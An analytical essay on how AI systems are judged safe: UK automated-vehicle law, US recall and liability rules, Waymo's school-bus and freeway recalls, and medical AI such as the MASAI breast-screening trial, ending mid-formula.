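Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges both for particular places and circumstances, so a car that drove well on motorways but misread roundabouts could be authorised for motorways only. Restricting where a car can drive itself is one of the two ways a maker can satisfy a design standard.

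The minister must also prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. A fleet can achieve one aim and miss the other. For example, a fleet that matches Goodall's model driver would have a third fewer crashes per mile than average, but total crashes would rise if cheap rides led it to drive more than one and a half times the miles it replaced.

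A good overall record gives a company little legal protection once its cars are in service. The minister may change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation over a single traffic infraction by one vehicle, and may suspend it on suspicion while investigating. But the minister does not have to act, and could leave a very safe fleet in service or bar it only from the junctions where its cars made mistakes.

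The UK Parliament also let the minister demand documents from the responsible company and require it to bring in staff for questioning. Withholding the information is an offence, so the company cannot lawfully conceal a known flaw when the minister asks about it. These powers do not themselves require the company to look for flaws.

The government published its draft statement in June 2026. The draft sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles. Most of them describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather.

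The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it because British trials are too small to produce enough data, human crash rates vary between types of road, and police records are unreliable in some areas. Crash statistics also arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. The lack of data is a strong reason, since at the British death rate a fleet would need to drive about 575 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it matched even the average driver.

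Instead, the department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, they will be as safe as careful drivers. That reasoning is more reliable for people than for software. A learner who brakes for an ordinary bus during a driving test will also brake for an articulated one, but software may not, as the robotaxi that hit an articulated bus showed. An examiner who watches a car drive well can therefore miss a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances.

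No principle forbids known flaws as such, and the minister need only have "particular regard" to the statement. But a car whose maker knew it drove into articulated buses would clearly fail to meet the principle on hazards, whatever its crash rate. So the behavioural approach can rule out many known flaws without a separate design standard.

Under the draft, vehicles should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would rule out the robotaxis Koopman describes, which endanger pedestrians, but it appears to permit a small increase in risk for one group if others gain enough. In the accompanying explanation, the department is stricter, saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Pedestrians would have a stronger claim if the final principle used that wording.

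### What the British consultations disputed

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier consulted on whether a vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, so the commissions left the choice to the minister.

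The dispute continued in 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which has the same title as the consultation paper, summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence. Some respondents thought the careful and competent standard would allow as many deaths as there are now and was too low for machines that never tire. Others considered it a realistic balance, and several warned that a higher standard would raise costs and delay the safety benefits. The same argument is behind RAND's estimates, but in Britain it is about whether to require more than a careful driver's level of safety, since few people defended the average driver as a benchmark.

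*Automated vehicles* (2025), a response by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), calls a careful human driver "a floor, not a ceiling". RoSPA warned that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences. It wanted companies to report near misses so that regulators could find dangerous patterns before anyone was hurt. These reports would also make it harder for a company to avoid learning of its own flaws.

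Other respondents said "absence of unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply and might conflict with the Act's phrase "acceptably safe". Some suggested checking a maker's design, testing and engineering practice before release, and comparing crash rates only once there was enough data. This makes statistical sense, because a new fleet has too little data for that comparison.

Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85 percent wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Many worried that sensors might fail to recognise children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. Such failures might barely change a fleet's overall safety figures.

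Respondents to the 2026 draft were split in the same way over how demanding the standard should be. CIHT (2026), a professional body for highways and transport, argued that automated vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation.

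MPs debated the rules on 25 November 2026. Salisbury reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) that the minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring vehicles after release. The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no requirements for the people who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their sensors. A badly recalibrated sensor could make a well-designed car dangerous, and no test of the original design would detect the fault.

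The government plans to put the final statement to Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

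### American self-certification and recall

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and seat belts. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets these minimum standards and leaves the remaining risk to state-law damages claims. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but the order did not require the systems to reach any level of safety. A company that adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary certified car can therefore put it into service without federal approval of how it drives.

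Federal law does compare overall safety in one case. A maker whose vehicle cannot meet the standards, perhaps because it has no mirrors, can ask for an exemption. One of the grounds is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. This test resembles GAMAB, but whether a maker has to pass it depends on the car's equipment, not how well the computer drives.

For everything else, the main federal remedy is the recall. A maker that learns of a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and remedy the defect for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. The defect must create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The European rules use the same phrase, but American law does not define it by comparison with a human driver.

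Two hypothetical fleets each drive a billion miles a year. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about 14 deaths over that distance.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 20 | 4 |
| Compared with human drivers | 48 percent more | 70 percent fewer |
| Pattern in the crashes | None that anyone can find | Two deaths from failing to detect the back half of articulated buses |
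| Likely outcome | No recall | Recall |
| Deaths per year afterwards | 20 | 2 |

Fleet B's maker can tell owners what is wrong and how it will fix it, while Fleet A's maker has nothing specific to announce or repair. NHTSA does not always need to know the engineering cause to prove a defect. In a 1975 case about broken truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures could be enough. But in that case NHTSA could point to the part that had failed. A high crash rate alone does not identify which part of the software, or which behaviour, the maker must correct.

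Recall law made more sense when people did all the driving. A sports car might crash often because it attracted reckless drivers, so its crash rate was weak evidence of a design flaw, and states dealt with bad drivers through licences and fines. When the manufacturer also supplies the driver, a poor overall record is evidence about the product. Fleet A avoids recall because federal law still has no equivalent to revoking a bad driver's licence.

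Fodouop proposes that NHTSA use the cars' recorded data to reconstruct and simulate each crash, then update its safety standards. Investigators would study Fleet A's crashes one at a time and might find causes that its maker had missed. Fodouop also warns that excessively strict standards could cause even more deaths than lax ones if they delayed safer cars. NHTSA would therefore use individual crashes to find out what to change, and total harm to decide how strict the standards should be.

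A recall is also less strict than the absolute design standard. Once a maker has given notice of a defect, it may not sell more vehicles with that defect, but the law doesn't automatically take existing vehicles off the road. Fleet B could often keep operating while engineers prepared an update, as long as NHTSA and the states did not object. Waymo has done several recalls through software updates.

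### Whether a good safety record is a defence in court

After a crash, an injured person can sue the vehicle's maker under state product liability law. In many states, the court compares the design's risks with the cost and drawbacks of making it safer, which lawyers call risk-utility balancing. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of the law treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

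Suppose a $20 million repair would prevent five deaths, and the court values preventing each death at $10 million. The repair's $50 million benefit exceeds its cost, so leaving it out makes the design defective. The court compares the car as sold with the same car after the repair. Apart from those five deaths, both versions save the same number of lives compared with human drivers, so the fleet's advantage over people does not affect the result. A maker that left out a reasonable repair therefore cannot defend the design by pointing to a good overall record.

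Total harm does matter when the alternative design brings dangers of its own. Under the Restatement, a design that would have saved the plaintiff is not a reasonable alternative if it would have introduced equal or greater dangers elsewhere. For example, a repair that saved pedestrians but caused even more deaths in rear-end crashes would not qualify.

If a car in the city kills someone three months after release, the maker can argue that the repair was not yet available when it put the car into service. The victim's family could reply that the repair would have been available if the maker had started work earlier, or that the maker could have restricted where the car drove. Courts are usually reluctant to count not selling the product as an alternative design. Design-defect law therefore gives only limited support to the view that the city should wait, though it may still hold the maker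 liable for some of the deaths.

Not every state uses this test alone. In California, a plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule dates from a 1978 case about a forklift-type loader. In California too, the maker would have to defend the feature that caused the injury and could not rely on the average safety of its fleet.

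Negligence law asks whether the maker took reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula: a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

This test also considers the precaution the maker failed to take. It is in effect ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1, so it can excuse a maker from a repair that ALARP would require.

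A good safety record can still help the maker as evidence. If a system has driven millions of miles in similar conditions without a certain kind of crash, the maker can argue that the danger was remote or that the company had no warning of it. The maker loses that argument when its own engineers have documented the flaw. Knowing about the flaw can also expose the maker to punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Complying with the federal safety standards does not exempt a maker from these claims.

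The Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s, shows that whether a car has a design flaw and how safe it is overall are separate questions. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars, and a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a badly burned passenger, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The law professor Gary Schwartz later found that the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car of its time. Ford still faced the recall and the verdict because the dispute was about the fuel tank.

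Courts have had few opportunities to apply these rules to automated driving. In 2023, Fodouop found that the handful of lawsuits over automated-driving crashes had been settled or dismissed, or were still pending. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death in a crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance feature and awarded $243 million. A human was supposed to be supervising that car, so the verdict doesn't show how a jury would treat a driverless fleet with a much better safety record than human drivers.

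The law professor Mark Geistfeld has proposed giving more weight to overall safety. Under his proposal, a maker that tested its system adequately before sale and warned the public about the remaining risk would not normally be liable when the system crashed while working as designed. This would protect makers from paying for every crash that a better program might have avoided. The protection is harder to justify when the tests revealed a flaw that the maker could have repaired but did not.

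### State permits

American states control who may drive, and roughly half have used that power to set their own rules for automated cars, which vary from state to state. California requires permits for testing and for public service. Texas long allowed driverless cars with few conditions, but a law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service.

A permit lets a state take a computer driver off the road without waiting for the maker to repair it, which federal recall law does not. California did this to Cruise in October 2023. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. After this one incident, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and the company's misleading account of the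 crash. It did not base the suspension on a finding that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

States could also use permits to stop a company like the owner of Fleet A, whose cars have a poor record but no identifiable defect, if their laws let officials act on crash rates. So far, their enforcement tools deal mainly with particular behaviour. Since July 2026, for example, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Each notice concerns one manoeuvre, and police can issue it whatever the company's crash rate.

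## The Waymo school bus and freeway recalls

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but some of them were illegally driving past stopped school buses. Because children may be crossing the road, Texas requires drivers in both directions to stop while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop sign, unless a divided highway separates them from the bus. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to a design fault, and the company kept its cars running while it installed a repair. A year later it had a similar problem with freeway work zones and took its cars off freeways, partly because California ordered it to.

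### A fault in predicting what the bus would do

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how they predicted the movements of other road users. With the new version, a car might stop correctly for a school bus, then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

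On 22 September a Waymo car with no safety driver drove around a school bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the federal regulator NHTSA, describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus. It passed close to the students, then went past the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

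The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own bus footage. A district police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, but the cameras had recorded a series of violations. The district eventually released 19 videos, recorded between 19 August and 14 November according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

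Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

That fault probably doesn't explain every violation. The district's recordings begin in August, before most cars had the faulty version, and Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had another cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault. The November update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe in its filing.

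### The Austin district asks Waymo to stop

The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. In their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law".

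The five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than the letter suggests. The last was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, so all five cars could still have had the old software. But the violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

On 24 November NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating during those hours, but did not order it to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 1 December, after every car had received the repair, the district recorded a 20th violation. The district repeated its request three days later, and its spokesperson told the local newspaper Community Impact that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations".

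Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, and Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* points out that the announcement did not explain why Waymo had turned down the district's request. Waymo did make two claims in the announcement that could serve as reasons: that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and that the update had made them better than people at stopping for school buses. Both claims appear in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

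The first claim is an argument from total harm. The second makes the same kind of comparison for one situation. If true, it would be a better answer to the district, because a good record on other streets doesn't protect a child getting off a bus. Waymo also said its cars had proceeded cautiously when no one was present, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. That does not fit the district's account of the student in the road.

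The district asked for more than a design standard requires. A maker can remove a known flaw, but it can't guarantee that its cars will never break a law, and no human driver could either.

Even so, Waymo failed the design standard between October, when its engineers found the cause, and 17 November. It knew about the flaw and had a repair on the way, and it could have kept the cars off the road during school travel hours. Whether it failed the standard after 17 November is less clear. Waymo had removed the known flaw, and the violation on 1 December showed that the behaviour continued but did not reveal the cause. The basic standard required nothing more until engineers found the new cause. The broader version, which also covers flaws a careful maker would have found, might have required Waymo to stop, depending on how quickly such a maker could have found this one.

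### A remote worker's wrong answer

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The violations continued, reaching a total of 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

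NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which nobody was hurt. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on a four-lane Austin street. Its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. Four human drivers passed the bus before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop signs, and the driver behind it did the same.

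School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, because the agency has published only preliminary facts and has not yet determined the probable cause. But this violation clearly differs from the fault Waymo recalled. The software had stopped the car and sent the right query, so a better prediction of the bus's movements would not have helped.

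A design standard can still apply, because Waymo designed a procedure that let one person's mistake override the car's caution. Waymo could change that procedure, for instance by requiring a second worker to confirm the answer. Whether the procedure counts as a known flaw depends on how often remote workers had made this mistake before, which Waymo has not disclosed. Under a net-benefit threshold, the worker's mistake counts against Waymo just as a software error would.

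### Most incidents came after the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. NHTSA is keeping the totals confidential, as the news site Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

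Without those totals, it is hard to tell how well the repair worked. The period after the repair was much longer than the one before it, and the fleet was growing. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before the repair and 21 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by 65 percent.

The Austin figures are too small to show whether the repair worked. The district recorded five violations between the end of the rollout and 12 January, a period of about five school weeks, excluding holidays. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number was seven or eight. Even if the repair had no effect, there would be five or fewer violations by chance about a quarter of the time.

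Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while in Atlanta, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, reports depend on people seeing the violations happen.

### Whether Waymo was worse than human drivers

Human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's school bus violations. The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it installed the cameras. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, that averages about 194 a week. Waymo's vehicles averaged 1.5 a week, less than 1 percent of the total.

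But Waymo also had a small share of the traffic. Its cars were worse than people if their share of the violations was larger than their share of encounters with stopped buses. The break-even point is 1.5 ÷ 194, or about 1 in 130 encounters.

| Waymo's share of encounters with stopped buses | Waymo's violation rate compared with people's |
|---|---|
| 1 in 65 | Half |
| 1 in 130 | Equal |
| 1 in 650 | Five times |
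| 1 in 1,300 | Ten times |

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was "perhaps 10x worse", which corresponds to the last row. The true figure is uncertain, but Waymo probably was worse in the autumn of 2025. It then had about 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas, each driving roughly 1,000 miles a week, about four times as far as an ordinary car. If 500 of them were in Austin, they drove as much as 2,000 ordinary cars. Waymo would then match human drivers only if all other driving in the city, which has about a million people, equaled that of just 260,000 ordinary cars, which seems too low.

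Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a fleet drives far more than one person. The number of violations per encounter is a better measure.

To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know how often a Waymo car met a bus with its stop sign out and had room to pass, since a car stuck behind another stopped car can't pass illegally. They would need the same count for human drivers, which the bus cameras could supply if someone counted the cars that stopped as well as those that didn't. They would also need to know the software version, as well as the car's speed and distance from the nearest child, because passing slowly when no children are nearby is less dangerous than passing at full speed while children cross.

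NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the company gave no figures in its filing.

Good evidence about illegal passing of school buses would take less time to collect than evidence about deaths, because cars meet school buses often. If people passed illegally in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. Waymo's safety chief claims that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week. So if the repaired cars were better than people, Waymo could have shown it within weeks by publishing its counts.

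The lack of collisions proves much less, because 24 passes without one are consistent with a risk as high as one collision in eight passes.

### What a pause in Austin would have cost

Waymo's fleet easily passes a net-benefit test on its overall record, but the district asked only for a pause in one city for about eight hours each school day. A fairer version of the test compares the harm that pause would have prevented with the harm it would have caused.

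Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply that its cars prevent one crash involving serious injury or death for every 4.9 million miles they drive in place of people. If they drove 100,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours in question, a pause would have led to one extra serious crash every 49 weeks. Over the same period, it would have prevented about 74 illegal passes, at a rate of 1.5 a week. On these assumptions, the pause would have reduced serious harm only if more than 1 in 74 passes seriously injured or killed somebody.

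Human drivers make 7,000 such passes a year in Austin. If those passes were that dangerous, they would seriously hurt or kill about 95 people a year beside the city's school buses, and nobody has reported anything close to that. Total harm was probably lower with Waymo's cars running, even before the repair, unless their passes were much more dangerous than human ones. If the cars drove only 20,000 miles a week in those hours, the break-even risk would be 1 in 370 per pass. At that risk, human drivers would still seriously hurt or kill 19 people a year in these passes.

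Two assumptions weaken this estimate: that passengers would otherwise have travelled with average human drivers, and that Waymo's national record holds in Austin, where the insurance institute's study found only two comparable crashes.

Waymo also had options besides running the cars as usual or stopping them. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Either measure could have preserved most of the benefit while removing much of the danger. A net-benefit threshold doesn't require either measure, because the fleet meets the threshold without them, but someone trying to minimise harm would have considered both before refusing the district's request.

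### Freeway work zones

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents. Waymo temporarily took its cars off freeways, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software.

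The cars later returned to freeways, and the problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered a work zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic.

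On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, recounts that Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else too. The withdrawal was therefore compulsory in California and voluntary in other states. Later that month Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, reporting no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It had no finished repair, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. (A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already repaired that fault.)

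Although the flaw remains, Waymo has met the design standard since it withdrew from the freeways, because its cars no longer drive where the flaw matters. Whether it met the standard in October depends on when its engineers recognised that the June repair was not enough. If they knew after the first few incidents, Waymo should have left the freeways weeks before California acted.

Waymo's net benefit is less certain on freeways than it was in Austin. The insurance institute's study excluded freeways, where human drivers have fewer deaths per mile, so Waymo's advantage there could be much smaller. The danger also falls on road workers, who may gain nothing from the service. Waymo's work-zone incidents have not affected its crash record, much like the flaw in Burton's imaginary car that endangered highway construction workers.

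In both cases Waymo had a good overall record, a repair that did not end the problem, and no reported collisions. Its responses differed partly because California's DMV could restrict its permit, while a school district could only make requests. Leaving the freeways also disrupted Waymo's service less, since its cars could still use other streets, whereas the pause in Austin would have covered both rush hours.

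Waymo can also point out that when it refused the district in December, it had installed a repair that it believed worked, whereas in November 2026 it had no repair to offer. That is a reasonable defence of the refusal, but not of keeping its cars running through school hours from 30 October to 17 November 2025, when it knew the cause but had not finished installing the repair.

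## Medical AI and general-purpose models

Even in Austin, where buses had cameras, nobody could be sure how Waymo's cars compared with human drivers. The harm from other kinds of AI is even harder to count. A tumour that software misses may go unnoticed for years, and if somebody uses a chatbot's advice to build a weapon, the chatbot's maker may never find out.

### Clearance by comparison with an older device

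Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market through a comparison with a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a moderate-risk device if the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

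This is close to GAMAB, the railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as an existing one, but the benchmark is another device, not a doctor. Software could match a mediocre predicate and still read scans worse than a radiologist, although the FDA often wants to see how well doctors perform with the software. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, the maker can ask the FDA to judge its risks and benefits directly, and the device can then become the predicate for later ones. Unlike GAMAB, American device law therefore has a way to assess the first product of its kind.

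Small losses can build up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the FDA accepted any tool that found at least 98 percent as many cancers as its predicate. If five successive tools each only just passed, the last might find about 90 percent (0.98⁵) as many cancers as the original. The FDA has no such general threshold, but every test of equivalence must allow some difference, because no study can show that two devices perform identically.

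A new version of a model can also improve overall but keep an old weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an FDA-cleared program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent for the older one. It gave the top score to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version.

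The newer version would pass GAMAB. It is harder to tell whether it has a known flaw, because some interval cancers grow quickly and did not exist at the time of screening, and others do not show up on a mammogram. Only cancers visible on the original mammogram can count against the software, so someone has to review those images before applying a design standard.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

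The Swedish MASAI trial compared mammogram reading by radiologists with and without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram first. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, two read those that scored 10, and the software helped them look for cancers. The trial therefore tested a division of work between radiologists and software, and provides little evidence about software working alone.

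After the first 80,033 women had been screened, the researchers checked that screening with AI was not finding fewer cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates at that stage as 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The final figures were better.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
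| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

The main question was whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher than the control group's. This corresponds to k = 1.2 in a net-benefit threshold, which is more lenient than requiring any improvement. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI support passed because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20 percent limit, but at k = 1 the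 result would have been inconclusive.

Proving a real 12 percent reduction would take a much larger trial. To have an 80 percent chance of showing it with 95 percent confidence, each group would need about

2.49² × (0.00176 + 0.00155) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 465,000 women

or 930,000 altogether, nearly nine times as many as in MASAI. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and meanwhile hospitals would go without a method that saves radiologists almost half their reading time. That saving is a fair reason for a lenient margin, though a count of missed cancers leaves it out.

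The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. With about 53,000 women in each group, the AI-supported group had roughly 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 63 might have appeared more than two years later, while others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated needlessly. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many deaths the earlier diagnoses prevent.

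### Software that is worse for some patients

In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density, though not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Other software has served some patients badly. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that a program American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care underrated the needs of Black patients. It predicted the cost of care, and the health system had been spending less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Once the researchers had traced the cause, the flaw was fully known, and the maker could remove it by predicting illness instead of cost.

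The harder case is software that helps most patients while its makers are still working on a known flaw. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that mammography already works less well for women with extremely dense breasts, who have up to twice the average risk of breast cancer. Suppose a new program makes screening even less effective for these women because its developers trained it on too few images of them. A clinic screens 100,000 women, 10,000 of whom have extremely dense breasts.

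| Women | Cancers present | Two radiologists miss | Radiologists with AI miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dense breasts | 120 | 48 | 60 |
| All others | 540 | 135 | 108 |
| Total | 660 | 183 | 168 |

The program passes a net-benefit threshold with k = 1, because the clinic misses 15 fewer cancers overall. But it fails a design standard, because it misses 12 more cancers in women with dense breasts and its makers know why. Those women could also object that the clinic has transferred risk to them.

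The clinic can also combine the two policies in the table. A mammogram shows how dense the breast is, so the clinic can send the dense cases to two radiologists and use the program for everyone else. It then misses 48 + 108 = 156 cancers, fewer than under either policy alone, and the program no longer reads the scans where its flaw matters. Someone trying to minimise missed cancers and someone who supports the design standard would therefore both choose this arrangement. A similar solution is usually much harder to apply to cars, because sorting patients is easier than keeping a car away from school buses.

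The conflict returns if the clinic cannot identify the patients at risk. If the program failed for women with a gene variant that nobody tests for, the clinic would have to choose between 183 and 168 missed cancers. In a clinic with no radiologists, the program would find 60 of the 120 cancers in women with dense breasts, and without it nobody would find any. A rule that withheld the program from these women because it works better for others would harm the group it was meant to protect.

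Developers often need sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to find such flaws, but European law restricts its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, widens an exception that allows such data to be used to detect and correct bias. Makers of high-risk systems could already use the exception, and now hospitals and the makers of other systems can too, if they have no adequate substitute for the data and delete it afterwards. The new permission does not require them to look for bias.

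### No single human baseline

Breast-screening software does one job, which radiologists did before. A general-purpose model writes programs, drafts contracts and answers medical questions, so a human baseline would have to combine programmers, lawyers and doctors. Often, people without the model would search the web or leave the question unasked rather than consult an expert.

Suppose that 2 percent of a model's medical answers are harmful, compared with 1 percent of doctors' answers and 4 percent of what people find by searching. The model is twice as dangerous as a doctor and half as dangerous as a search. If a share x of its users would otherwise have searched and the rest would have seen a doctor, the model reduces harm when

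4x + 1(1 − x) > 2

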